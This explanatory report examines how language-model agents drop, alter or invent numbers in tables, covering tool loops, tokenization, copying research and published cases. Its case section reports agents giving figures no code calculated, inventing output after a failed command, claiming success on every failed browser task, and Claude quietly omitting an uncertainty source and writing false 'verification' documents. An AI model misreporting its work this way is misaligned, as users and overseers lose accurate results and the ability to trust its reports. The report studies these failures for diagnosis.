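# How language-model agents invent or corrupt numbers in tables and long data

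## The steps between a table and an agent's answer

Language-model agents combine a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with ordinary software that can open files, query databases and run code. Businesses and researchers use them for numerical work such as adding up a year's sales, tidying a spreadsheet or pulling figures from a database into a written summary. The agents sometimes drop numbers, change their digits or make them up, even when the table would fit on half a page. Finding where a value went wrong requires knowing the steps it passes through, which a small hypothetical example can show.

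A shop keeps a file called sales.csv with one row for each month of the year and four numeric columns, for a total of 48 values. CSV is a plain-text format that puts each row on its own line and separates the columns with commas. Forty-seven values are plain numbers, but somebody typed the June revenue by hand and added a dollar sign and a thousands comma.

| Month | Orders | Revenue | Refunds | Shipping |
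|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan | 412 | 18734.50 | 611.20 | 1902.75 |
| Feb | 388 | 17205.90 | 548.00 | 1811.40 |
| Mar | 455 | 20918.35 | 702.15 | 2096.10 |
| Apr | 431 | 19640.80 | 655.45 | 1988.30 |
| May | 467 | 21377.25 | 590.60 | 2143.85 |
| Jun | 502 | $23,081.60 | 834.90 | 2310.20 |
| Jul | 489 | 22465.15 | 771.35 | 2254.95 |
| Aug | 476 | 21892.70 | 698.80 | 2187.60 |
| Sep | 443 | 20156.45 | 624.25 | 2041.15 |
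| Oct | 498 | 22903.10 | 745.70 | 2290.50 |
| Nov | 561 | 26348.95 | 912.05 | 2587.35 |
| Dec | 634 | 30127.40 | 1288.50 | 2921.80 |

The owner asks an agent for the year's total revenue and for a cleaned copy of the file, with every entry in the same plain format. The correct total is 264,852.15, and the correct copy differs from the original in one cell.

### From the file to the context

*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes the language model at the centre of an agent as a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or part of one, from the tokens before it. The software draws a token from the predicted distribution, adds it to the input and repeats. Because the draw is random, the same input can give different outputs, so an agent may get the shop's total right one day and wrong the next.

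A model that only produces text cannot open sales.csv itself, but it can make a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names an action and its details. Another program, called the harness, carries out the action and returns the result to the model. *How tool use works*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, states that "the model never runs anything on its own." Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) notes that some people use "harness" to mean only the loop that executes calls, while others use it for everything in the agent apart from the model. This report uses the broader sense because any of that software can drop or alter a value.

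Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request and its standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a final message or a tool call. If it is a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and runs the model again, repeating this until a response contains no tool call. For the shop's request, the first response would probably be a call to print the contents of sales.csv. The harness would run the command and append the resulting thirteen lines of text (a header and twelve months) to the prompt.

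The June revenue is now in two places, on the disk and in the context. The context is all the text the model takes as input to produce its next token: the instructions, the request, its own earlier output and the results of earlier tool calls. Its maximum length is called the context window. The model's parameters stay fixed during use, so all the information it has about this particular shop is in the context. If the harness cuts off long outputs and the text stops after ten lines, the agent has only nine months of data. October, November and December are still in the file, but the model cannot access them unless it makes another tool call.

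Software called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens before the model processes it, and model families cut numbers differently. According to *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, mostly splits numbers into single characters, while the open model Olmo3 mainly groups digits in threes and gives the decimal point its own token. OpenAI's open models and the newer models in Meta's Llama family have a token for every number of one, two or three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). In *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), token counts from September 2026 for two Claude models are consistent with grouping digits in threes from the start of the number.

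When digits are grouped in threes from the left, removing the comma from the June cell changes the groups, because the comma interrupts the run of digits. The groups in $23,081.60 are 23, 081 and 60, while those in 23081.60 are 230, 81 and 60. A person can clean the cell by deleting the dollar sign and the comma, but a model that writes out the clean version has to produce a different sequence of tokens from the one it read.

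### Passing the file name or retyping the values

There are two routes from here to a total and a clean copy. On one of them, the model writes a short program that refers to the file by name:

```
import csv
total = 0
with open("sales.csv") as f:
    for row in csv.DictReader(f):
        total += float(row["Revenue"].replace("$", "").replace(",", ""))
print(round(total, 2))
```

The program contains a file name and a column name but no revenue figures. The tokens the model samples while writing it cannot turn June's 23081 into 23018, because June's digits go from the disk to the processor without passing through the model. Only one number, 264852.15, comes back into the context, and the model has to copy it once, into its answer. A few more lines would write the cleaned table to a new file, so the model would not have to reproduce any of the 48 values.

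On the other route, the model retypes the values. It makes the clean copy by calling a file-writing tool and generating the whole table, token by token, as the file's content. It gets the total by adding the twelve figures in its own text, or just states a sum. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025), a close reading of 900 agent runs, calls this "eye-balling" the data.

Agents have often retyped data because of how the surrounding software passes it along. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes most agent frameworks as "copy-as-text at every interface", in which inputs become text, the model generates the details of each tool call as text, and outputs return as text. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives the example of an agent moving a meeting transcript from a document store to a sales database. The transcript goes through the model twice, first as the result of one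 call and then as the content of the next, and Anthropic warns that models may make more copying mistakes when documents are large or data structures complex. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* compares two ways of checking expense claims for twenty employees with 50 to 100 items each. If the model adds up the items itself, more than 2,000 lines go into its context. If a script does the sums, only the two or three people over budget appear there.

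To tell whether the model copied the numbers itself, one has to check where the agent's script gets them. Some scripts in Roig's runs open a CSV file by name, while others contain the full text of the file, pasted in by the model. A script of the second kind computes an exact sum of whatever the model typed. If the model miscopied the June figure as 23018.60, the script adds that wrong figure to the total.

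How much the model rewrites also matters. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (Cheng, Weber and colleagues, 2025) discusses a program that asks a model to add one link to a network of citations. The model can either generate the entire updated network, which the paper describes as prone to hallucination, or issue an instruction that changes a single entry in place. Similarly, only June needs correcting in the shop's table, and retyping the whole table exposes 47 correct values to error for no benefit.

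The file-name route is still not safe by itself. The Python library pandas can convert a column to numbers and turn any entry it fails to parse into a missing value, which its sum then skips. A script that uses this option on the revenue column leaves out June and prints 241770.55. But the script is still there afterwards, so anyone can read it, run it again and find the line at fault. When a digit changes during retyping, the only evidence is a mismatch with the file.

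### Fabricated, corrupted and omitted values

A fabricated value is one that an agent states as fact although the available data does not support it. If the output of a file read stopped after September but the agent's cleaned copy lists a December revenue of 24310.75, the agent fabricated that figure. Even the correct figure, 30127.40, would be a fabrication, because the agent would have had no basis for it.

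A corrupted value exists in the source, but the output reproduces it wrongly. In the simplest case the digits change, as when June's 23081.60 becomes 23018.60. A correct number can also end up in the wrong place, as when July's shipping cost appears in the August row. *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents whose tools return wrong data, includes changed numbers and stale values among its forms of corruption. A stale value here would be a refund figure that was correct in an older version of sales.csv but is now wrong.

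An omitted value is one that should appear in the output but does not. The copy might skip from March to May, losing April's four values, or keep the April row but leave the refunds cell empty.

It can be hard to tell a miscopied number from an invented one by the output alone. A June revenue of 23018.60 is almost certainly a bad copy, but 24500.00 could be a very bad copy or an invention. Only the trace, the full record of messages, tool calls and results, shows whether the true figure was ever in the context.

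Two other faults give the owner a wrong number without any of the above. The agent may receive only nine months of real figures, add them correctly, and report the sum, 185,472.70, as the year's total. Or it may choose the wrong method. It could add up the orders column and report 5,756, or subtract refunds and report 255,869.20, which would correctly answer a question about net revenue. Roig describes a case in which a model was asked to count orders above a certain amount and compared the threshold with the order's ID number. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of agents on business software, makes similar distinctions, with separate error classes for invented information, faulty logic, and guesses that the agent could have checked.

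These errors need different checks. Counting the rows would expose the nine-month total but not a transposed digit. Comparing each copied value with the source would catch the transposed digit but not the mistaken use of the orders column, because an agent can copy every value in the wrong column correctly.

### Why a wrong number is hard to notice

If the script above tried to read a column called "Revenues", Python would stop with an error message and print no total. The owner would know that something had failed, and in most cases the agent would too, because the message goes into its context. But a script that drops June prints 241770.55 instead of 264852.15, in the same place and format. This is a silent failure, a wrong result with no error or warning. The owner asked for the total because they didn't know it, so they have little to compare the result with.

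Errors in single cells are even harder to notice. Swapping two digits in the June figure lowers the annual total by 63 dollars, about 0.02 per cent, so the total still looks plausible.

The agent may also overlook the problem. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) introduces the term "silent ingestion" for cases where an agent immediately treats damaged tool output as valid, without retrying or flagging it, and builds an answer on it. Missing rows are harder to notice than an error message such as "permission denied", because nine tidy rows of sales figures look like a complete file to anyone who does not count them. The agent's answer is often still fluent, because the model produces a fitting continuation of any input. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of one agent system in daily use, calls such failures "fail-plausible", meaning that the output has the form of a healthy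 result but the content of a failed one.

The agent's closing message is also weak evidence. In Anthropic's example of a flight-booking agent, whether the reservation exists in the database matters more than the agent's statement that the flight is booked. Likewise, when an agent says that all 48 values are now clean, the only way to check is to open the new file.

### More calls, or more copies?

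The shop's request might take two or three tool calls. Longer jobs take far more, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds in a single turn. Suppose the owner then asks the agent to sort the months by revenue, add a profit column, convert everything to euros, and restore the original table. Researchers have measured errors building up over sequences like this, but the cause is harder to establish.

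Errors may accumulate only because each call adds another chance for one, not because the agent gets worse. If a value survives one retyping with probability p, and the values fail independently, then all 48 survive k retypings with probability p^(48k). With p at 0.999, the table stays intact through one retyping about 95 per cent of the time, and through five about 79 per cent of the time. Calls that pass only a file name would not count towards k, because they don't retype the values.

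The other possibility is that p itself falls as the number of calls grows. Each result lengthens the context and may surround the table with similar numbers, which could lower p. When the conversation nears the limit of the context window, Codex, for one, replaces it with a shorter version, and the model may then be working from a condensed account of the table. If p does fall with more calls, even twenty calls unrelated to sales.csv would make the next retyping less reliable.

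An experiment could separate the effect of retyping values from the effect of making unrelated calls by holding the number of retypings fixed and varying the number of calls between them. If only the retypings cause errors, keeping the values out of the model's output is enough, however long the job. If the calls also cause errors, longer jobs are riskier, and even a single figure copied into the final answer becomes less trustworthy the later it comes.

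## Reported cases of invented data

The shop and its sales file are hypothetical, but users have published accounts of agents misreporting real data. Most are blog articles, bug reports and forum posts about a single session, and few include all of the file, prompt, model name and trace. Well-documented accounts of a small table changing over several tool calls are especially rare. There is better evidence of agents giving figures they had not calculated.

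### Numbers that no code had calculated

Online Journalism Blog's *I tested AI tools on data analysis* (2025) put questions about a 10,000-row file on gender pay gaps to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. It found that the chatbots often, but not always, ran code to get their answers. Someone who uploads a spreadsheet may assume that they always do.

In *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets*, from September 2026, the data-science website KDnuggets gave three small files to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and asked ordinary business questions. One file listed 40 orders with their order, shipping and delivery dates. The reply ended with a warning that "only 22 of 50 orders" had delivery dates and that the other 28 were still pending. The 22 was right, but only 18 of the 40 orders were pending. No code in the session had calculated or printed a 50 or a 28. Because 22 and 28 add up to 50, checking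 the arithmetic would not have revealed the error.

The second file had 59 rows of sales by region and year. When asked which region performed best, the model named Asia-Pacific, with "$3.68M total sales" and 32 per cent of revenue. The region's sales add up to 3675.49, and its share is 30.4 per cent. The file gives no currency or unit for sales, so the dollar sign and the "M" have no basis in it. According to the session log, this run executed no code. The model had printed a few lines of Python and written figures underneath them. Since the leading digits match the true total, it probably didn't guess the whole number. It may have had the rows in its context and added them up itself.

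Running code did not always prevent errors. In a separate, slower run, GPT-5.6 Luna queried the same file and then wrote that Asia-Pacific was more than 60 per cent above two US regions combined, when the real gap is 2.8 per cent. Another comparison in the same paragraph was correct.

KDnuggets then pasted each first answer into a new session, attached the file again and asked the model to verify every number. For the orders file, the model ran code and corrected 50 to 40 and 28 to 18. For the third file, on Olympic athletes, the first answer had correctly given an average height of 176.5 cm for medallists and 176.2 cm for the others. The model ran no code this time and changed the second figure to 175.5 cm, which KDnuggets could not reproduce with any consistent grouping of the data. The model then used the larger difference to argue that taller athletes win more medals.

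Remediate Labs' *My Agent Ran for 58 Seconds and Made Up Every Number* describes a more extreme case, in which an agent was supposed to fetch the logs of failed software builds and explain them. Its report contained run IDs, branch names and timestamps, but when the developer checked the trace, it showed a single model response and no tool calls. The developer blamed the standing instructions, which let the model answer once it had "enough information", and rewrote the task prompt to require tool calls. The next trace showed three tool calls and a report with real run IDs. That fits the developer's explanation, but outputs vary between runs, and the article shows only one trace from before the change and one from after it.

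### Results reported after a failed command

In *Agent fabricates successful execution output after tool failure*, a bug report from early 2026, the user enchantress1016 describes asking the open-source agent OpenClaw for a Python script that reads a CSV file and outputs basic statistics. OpenClaw was running inside NemoClaw, Nvidia software that isolates an agent from the rest of the computer. The agent's command failed with the message "python: command not found", but the agent replied with column statistics and row counts and said it had saved the script. According to enchantress1016, the file paths were also fake, which anyone can check by looking for the files on the disk. The request never named a CSV file, so there may not have been any data to analyze.

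People disagree about why this happened. The bug report places the likely cause in OpenClaw's loop and says the error was silently discarded, which would have left the model with no sign that anything had failed when it produced the statistics. Wu Long, in *Your Agent Lied About Running the Code*, retells what appears to be the same incident but writes that the software did pass the error to the model, which ignored it. A log of the model's input would show which account is right, but enchantress1016 posted none and did not name the model. Controlled tests such as *RITE* avoid this problem because the researchers know exactly what each tool returned. Schackenberg (2026) proposed a fix that makes the "python" command available in NemoClaw but leaves the invented output to OpenClaw's developers, so another failed command could still trigger the same behaviour.

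A programmer's account from May 2026 is more detailed, but the errors it describes have too many possible causes to isolate one. In *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh\*t Up*, therealjhuber describes building an app with Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Late in a very long session, the model twice reported a security attack that had not happened. The programmer then asked for a handover document and explicitly told the model not to hallucinate. In the document, the model wrote that a command had returned a bogus run of integers from 404 to over 1,000, when it had returned an empty list. The model found this error itself when it reread the document.

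The programmer suspects that the session's length made things worse, but had also switched from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 that same week. yurukusa (2026), in *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?*, collects user reports that point to a different trigger. Claude Code can run several tool calls at once, and if one fails it may cancel the others, leaving empty results that the model sometimes fills with plausible output. Some users wrote that going back to Opus 4.7 solved the problem. yurukusa sells a handbook on such failures and offers no controlled comparison, so this is little more than a lead to follow up. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents another cause in Claude Code. When the software condenses a long session into a summary, it can record partial output from a command that timed out as a confirmed result, which is then treated as fact in later sessions.

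### Values that move within a small table

*The Real Reason Claude Code Miscounts Commas in CSV Editing* describes an informal test in which Claude Opus 4.5 was asked to fill four cells in an otherwise empty row of 100 columns. It placed three entries correctly but put a phone number meant for column 58 in column 59. In a second trial, with one entry, the row had 98 commas instead of 99. A third trial, in a fresh session, produced 100 commas.

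No digits changed in any of these trials, but in a real table a shift of one column would put a correct number under the wrong heading, which is a corrupted value in the sense used earlier. A long run of identical commas is also unusual to copy, and the shop's table has no such run. The write-up is inconsistent about the second trial, giving the target as column 47 but counting 48 commas before the entry as correct, which would be right for column 49.

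The author had previously seen the same problem with GPT-4 on a product file and had solved it by having the model write an editing script, which worked on the first attempt. The article concludes that miscounting is probably common to language models in general, but three trials on one model and a recollection of another are not enough to show that.

The forum thread *Claude continues to drop the ball* is closer to everyday use but has much less evidence. A user reports that Claude repeatedly cited values that were not in the simple lists of measurements by date they had uploaded. When the user asked which line of the file contained a particular total, Claude searched, failed to find it and asked whether it had made the number up. Other members asked for the file, the prompt and the output, but the user posted none of them. One of those members had used Claude for spreadsheet work, mostly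 formatting, without trouble.

### Sessions that went well

There are also first-hand accounts of agents handling data reliably. In *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*, the political scientist Tom Pepinsky describes giving Claude Code a CSV file of survey data and asking for a regression and plots. The agent wrote and executed the scripts, in Pepinsky's judgement better and faster than he could have, but it sometimes misinterpreted basic regression output. Pepinsky gives no error counts. He argues that executing a script verifies it, but a script can run correctly and still measure the wrong thing. In the KDnuggets test, a valid script measured delivery time from the shipping date and got 2.6 days, although customers had waited an average of 6.09 days from the date of their order.

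In January 2026 the political scientist Andy Hall released a paper that Claude Code had produced by replicating and extending his earlier study of voting by mail. Graham Straus then checked the work manually and independently. Straus and Hall (2026) conclude in *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?* that the agent did "a remarkably good job" in under an hour, with small mistakes of a kind that people also make. Hall said in the Niskanen Center's *Can AI vibe research replace social science* that Claude had the original paper and its replication files to plan from, so the task was well specified. In a larger controlled evaluation, Alizadeh et al. found that Claude Code and Codex can both reproduce a large share of social science findings.

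Qiu, Wei and Yan (2026, *Can Codex Handle Real-World Data Analysis?*) tested Codex in July 2026 on tasks from several existing benchmarks, but did not state which model it was running. The results varied widely by type of task.

| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Questions on Excel files and rules in images | 8 of 8 |
| Medical calculations with the inputs supplied | 921 of 1,100 |
| Payment fees under several interacting rules | 5 of 9 |
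| Questions that require linking several data files | 3 of 5 |
| Analysis of real biological data | 40 of 77 |

The three business tests in the table are small samples that Qiu and colleagues picked by hand, so the differences between those rows mean little. They report that Codex mostly went wrong by choosing a different definition, joining tables incorrectly or using the wrong data. For instance, when asked what percentage of certain orders had a five-star rating, Codex left out orders without a review, which the reference answer counted. When the testers added the correct definitions to the prompts for six tasks it had failed, Codex solved four of them.

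Qiu and colleagues don't list invented values among the main types of error, which is some reassurance about the calculated answers. But they don't report comparing every number in Codex's prose with the output of its code, so they could have missed an invented number in a passing remark, such as one about 50 orders.

In *Vibe physics*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a particle physics calculation, which led to a sound paper in two weeks instead of the usual year. But when he asked for a plot with an uncertainty band that combined three sources of uncertainty, Claude left one out because it looked too large, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. It also wrote "verification" documents containing coefficients that were not in the paper. The faked plot looks similar to the corrected one, so Schwartz had to go through the calculation step by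 step to find the problem.

### What a single session can establish

A session with its trace and source file can prove that a failure is possible and show what it looks like. The KDnuggets case does this well because it sets the false totals beside the code that gives the true ones. It cannot give a failure rate, because KDnuggets does not report how many runs it made. Counting complaints doesn't give a rate either. One issue that yurukusa lists had 15 reactions from other users by June 2026, but nobody knows how many sessions had no problem. People are also more likely to write about a session that went very badly or surprisingly well than about an ordinary one.

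The cause of an error can be hard to identify even when anyone can reproduce it. In the discussion *Large integer precision error in Bash command output rendering*, users found that when Claude Code ran a command to print 348555896224571969, the screen showed 348555896224571970. One user suspected the model's training data. Others noticed that JavaScript rounds the number the same way, and a developer who had merged a fix explained that only the display was wrong. The model had received the right digits, and in one user's example its written answer was correct. Someone who saw only a screenshot of the command output could have thought the model had corrupted the value.

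The models named in these accounts all predate the ones leading in December 2026, so the cases don't show whether newer models have the same faults. Some of the tests would be easy to repeat, especially the comma test, but a different result could come from a change in either the model or the harness.

Several of the accounts rely on the model's own explanation of what went wrong. In the forum thread, the user asked Claude to describe the failure "as a concept", and Claude wrote a fluent paragraph on confabulation and then, on request, a "brutal assessment" of its unfitness for data analysis. Such explanations are weak evidence because the model generates them after the event, and when the prompt already alleges a fabrication, the model is likely to produce a confession whether or not it is accurate. Schwartz noticed that under sustained pressure Claude would eventually give the answer he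 seemed to want. An admission is stronger evidence when it comes with a check that someone else can repeat. After the invented security attack, for example, Claude searched the files for the supposed malicious text and found no match.

Unprompted reports of success also need to be checked. *An agent's account of its own work is not evidence of what...* describes 160 runs of a browser agent, using two models and four tasks. Every time the agent failed, it reported that it had succeeded. A program caught the failures by comparing the final state of the web page with a condition the agent had never seen.

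## Copying numbers exactly

An agent that retypes a table has to write the right digits in the right order and stop at the right place. A language model has no counter to track its position, whereas an ordinary program would add one to a counter after each value. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* that the model has to work out its place in the list again for every token it writes, using only the text so far.

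### Finding the next value

Induction heads do much of the copying. An attention head is a part of the network that selects earlier tokens and carries information from them to the current position. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes an induction head as one that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines these heads by their ability to copy random sequences, though some also match more abstract patterns.

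Suppose a model is retyping the shop's table and has just written "Jun,502,". That text occurs once in the original, so matching it locates the next value to copy, June's revenue. In a long run of zeros, the last few tokens match in many places, so matching them doesn't show how far the model has got.

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, contrast this context-based method with a position-based one, in which the model works out that it is writing item k and fetches item k from the source. That would work on any list, but the distance between an item and its copy depends on the length of the list, so the model can't learn one fixed distance to look back. They prove that a transformer (the standard design for language models) with only one layer and the usual ways of encoding position cannot copy every string of up to five 0s and 1s. Two layers are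 enough in principle, but when they trained a small two-layer model to copy, it learned a mixture of the two methods. It attended partly to the markers around the string, which give a position, and partly to places where the nearby text matched. They infer from the way commercial models fail, without having looked inside them, that those models do something similar.

Stopping at the right point is a separate problem. If the source is 300 zeros, the next token is always another zero until the list ends, so the model needs the count to stop in the right place. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that in one class of transformers, rounding eventually erases the count. Beyond a certain run length, one more identical token no longer changes the prediction, so the model cannot write the whole run and then stop. The proof doesn't cover RoPE, a widely used way of encoding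 position, but the paper's small RoPE models had trouble too. At lengths near the longest they were trained on, they copied 97 per cent of random strings exactly but only 26 per cent of strings made of a single repeated letter, with large differences between training runs.

### Digits as tokens

The number of tokens a model generates to copy a number depends on the tokenizer. *Benford's Curse* (2025) gives the example of 2718281.828459045, which takes seven tokens when the digits are grouped in threes and seventeen when every character is its own token. Larger tokens give the model fewer chances to make an error, but it must choose each one from about a thousand digit groups instead of ten digits.

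Most research on number tokens concerns arithmetic. *IGC* (2025) notes that Llama 3.1 groups digits from the left, so a token's place value depends on the length of the number. The token 230 stands for 23,000 in 23081 but for 230,000 in 230815. Singh and Strouse (2024) found in *Tokenization counts* that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did arithmetic much better when commas forced the groups to start from the right, although the gap was smaller for larger models. These results are weak evidence about plain copying, because the model only has to repeat the same tokens and doesn't need their place values. They may matter more when the model has to change the format, as with June's $23,081.60.

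Unlike most text, random digits also give a model no help in recovering from a copying error. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that many tokens in ordinary text carry little risk of error because grammar and context largely determine them. In a column of revenue figures, only the source makes 23081 more plausible than 23018. Haque and colleagues compare the task to copying random bits.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked three small open models to copy random strings in the style of security keys, and the models got 43 to 67 per cent of them exactly right. For each token, Zhang and colleagues measured the margin, meaning the model's score for the correct token minus its score for the best alternative. Correct copies mostly had large margins, and errors clustered where the margin was close to zero. A small learned adjustment to the scores, together with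 rules for when to copy and when to stop, raised the share of exact copies by one model, Ministral-8B, from 43 to 100 per cent, which suggests that the correct token often scored only slightly below the wrong one. In one key, a model wrote "Ipv" for "IPv" and then carried on correctly. Because a model can resume copying correctly after an error, correct digits on either side of a digit are no evidence that it is correct.

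### The chance that every value survives

The earlier estimate of about a 79 per cent chance that all 48 of the shop's values stay correct through five retypings assumed that every value is equally likely to be copied correctly and that mistakes are independent. If each value is copied correctly with probability q, a list of N values is copied once without error with probability q^N. With q = 0.999, that is about 90 per cent for 100 values and 61 per cent for 500.

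When q is close to 1, the chance of a perfect copy, q^N, is roughly e^(−N(1−q)), so it depends on the expected number of mistakes, N(1−q). At q = 0.999, a copy of 500 values has half a mistake on average. A 99 per cent chance of copying all 500 correctly would require q to be about 0.99998, or one mistake in 50,000 values.

The same reasoning applies to the tokens within a value. If a number takes eleven tokens and the model copies each one correctly with probability s, the probability of copying the whole number correctly is q = s^11. For q to reach 0.999, the model can get only about one token in 11,000 wrong.

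If q is constant, the average share of values copied correctly should be the same for short and long lists. If mistakes are independent, repeated runs on lists of the same length should all have similar scores. Both predictions are easy to check against data.

### A test with up to 500 decimals

In January 2026, Haque and colleagues published a test of 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In each run, a model received 100, 300 or 500 numbers such as 56745205.12641613782888039275 and had to write Python code containing all of them. In Batch A, the code had to assign every number to its own variable. In Batch B, it had to add the numbers up without using lists or similar containers, so the model again had to write out each number as a separate constant. Each batch had 1,100 runs for each list size, making 6,600 in total.

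A program then searched the code for each original number as an exact string and counted a run as perfect if it found them all. Numbers that were rounded or had one wrong digit counted as missing, so the score doesn't distinguish corrupted values from omitted ones. It also ignores the order of the numbers and any extra numbers the model invented.

| Values in the list | Perfect runs, Batch A | Perfect runs, Batch B | Average share of values found | Runs with no expected value |
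|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 485 (44%) | 424 (39%) | 63.5% | not reported |
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 15.7% | 45.2% |
| 500 | 0 | 0 | 7.1% | 56.5% |

The average share of values found fell from 63.5 to 7.1 per cent as the list got longer, whereas it would have stayed the same if q were constant. The best model, OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B, found every value in every run with 100 values. On average, it found 74 per cent with 300 values and 36 per cent with 500.

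### Where the independence assumption fails

Runs of the same length also varied far more than they would if errors were independent. With 300 values, gpt-oss 20B found 53 per cent of them on average, but it found at least 214 in half of its runs and none in a quarter. If each value had independently had a 53 per cent chance of being found, the probability of a run with no matches would be about 1 in 10^98.

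Even at 100 values, where the models looked most reliable, the mistakes were not spread evenly. To check this, one can compare the share of runs that were perfect with q^100, where q is the model's average share of values found. The two would roughly match if every value had the same independent chance of being found.

| Model | Average share found | Perfect runs predicted by q^100 | Perfect runs observed |
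|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | 99.85% | 86% | 99% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.69% | 73% | 94.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.67% | 72% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 97.38% | 7% | 94.5% |

DeepSeek-R1 usually copied everything, but in the few runs that failed it left out nearly half the list. Llama 3.3 comes closest to the simple model, but its imperfect runs were missing almost exactly one value each, which could also happen if it repeatedly left out the same number.

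Other researchers have found the same kind of departure from q^N on related tasks. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and two Gemini 2.5 models do tasks without tools, such as replacing every letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet. q^N failed to describe accuracy for all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high and then dropped steeply, at between 7 and 344 steps depending on the combination.

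Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, likewise found that the formula fitted poorly on tasks including list reversal, which is similar to copying. They propose that small errors in attention add up across the context until the model picks a wrong token. Hou and colleagues do not commit to a cause.

There is some evidence of a similar drop in copying itself. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) trained models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens, then tested them on longer ones. Accuracy stayed near 100 per cent up to a length that differed between models, then collapsed. *Repeat After Me* (2024) found a more gradual decline, which depended heavily on how the model encoded position. Both papers tested strings longer than those the models had been trained to copy, so the drop could come much later in a commercial model. But a q measured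 on 100 values is a poor guide to copying 500, or to making a long chain of edits.

### What else could explain the lost values

A limit on output length, rather than trouble with copying, may explain some of the collapse in the transcription test. Haque and colleagues did not analyze the raw outputs, and they acknowledge that they can't rule out such a limit. Their results support this explanation. The best run of gpt-oss 120B contained 269 numbers when the list had 300 and 271 when it had 500. For gpt-oss 20B, the best runs contained 265 and 259. A model that was losing its place would be unlikely to produce almost the same count for both lists.

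The tokenizers may also have affected the results. All the perfect runs came from the two gpt-oss models, the two Llama 3 models and DeepSeek-R1 70B, which DeepSeek built on a Llama 3 model. These families put up to three digits in a token, so a decimal of this length takes 11 tokens. At least five of the other six models belong to families that *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* or *Benford's Curse* lists as using one token per digit. At that rate, the same decimal takes 29 tokens. None of the six had a perfect run at 100 values. Size doesn't explain this, because Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, found 99.7 per cent of the numbers, while a DeepSeek model with 236 billion found 45 per cent.

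A model that uses a separate token for each digit needs 2,900 tokens to read 100 of these decimals and another 2,900 to write them, not counting variable names. If the software running the models had a limit of a few thousand tokens, it could have cut off the answers, or even cut the prompt before the model received all the numbers. Having more tokens to copy could also have caused more real mistakes. A single limit for all the models can't fully explain the results, because Code Llama, one of the single-digit models, once reproduced 238 of 300 numbers.

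Runs with no matches became less common as the lists grew from 300 to 500 values, falling from 95.5 to 52 per cent for Qwen3-Coder and from 25 to 6.5 per cent for gpt-oss 20B. If length were the only cause, they should have become more common. A model that rounded every decimal to ten places would also score zero, even if it kept track of the list perfectly.

The test is therefore good evidence that a generated script can look complete while missing most of its data. It is a poor guide to how often a model miscopies a number it has received, because the decimals had 28 digits, while entries in the shop's table have at most seven, and the test included none of the leading closed models.

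### Copying tests on 2026 models

In later tests, stronger models copied random strings almost perfectly but had trouble with long runs of the same letter. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 lowercase letters, with 50 trials for each length and type of string. On long runs of one letter, the models sometimes wrote far too much, stopped early or returned nothing. When asked to copy 300 b's, Qwen3.5 wrote 79,984 characters. It also gave 112 empty answers, all to strings with repetition.

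This seems to contradict the point that random digits are hard because they offer no cues. But any short stretch of a random sequence is probably unique, so the model can easily find its place. The stronger models rarely seem to need help with the individual characters, and go wrong when many places in the source look alike. That may also be why Claude Opus 4.5 miscounted in the earlier test with a row of 100 commas.

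Wen and colleagues also found the problem in numerical data. In June 2026 they gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, comma-separated lists of 200 to 500 readings with two decimal places and asked for the same values as a Python list. The readings imitated physical signals such as the motion of a pendulum, and each list exactly repeated a cycle of 2 to 10 values. All five models failed on a substantial fraction of the lists and did worse on longer ones. Output limits probably don't explain these failures, because even the tightest limit allowed about 16 tokens per value.

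Such an error would be hard to spot in practice. If a model leaves out one whole cycle, the list is too short, but every remaining number is a real reading and the pattern looks unbroken. Real measurements seldom repeat this exactly, so these lists are close to a worst case. A column of mostly zeros or a price that stays the same for months might resemble them more closely.

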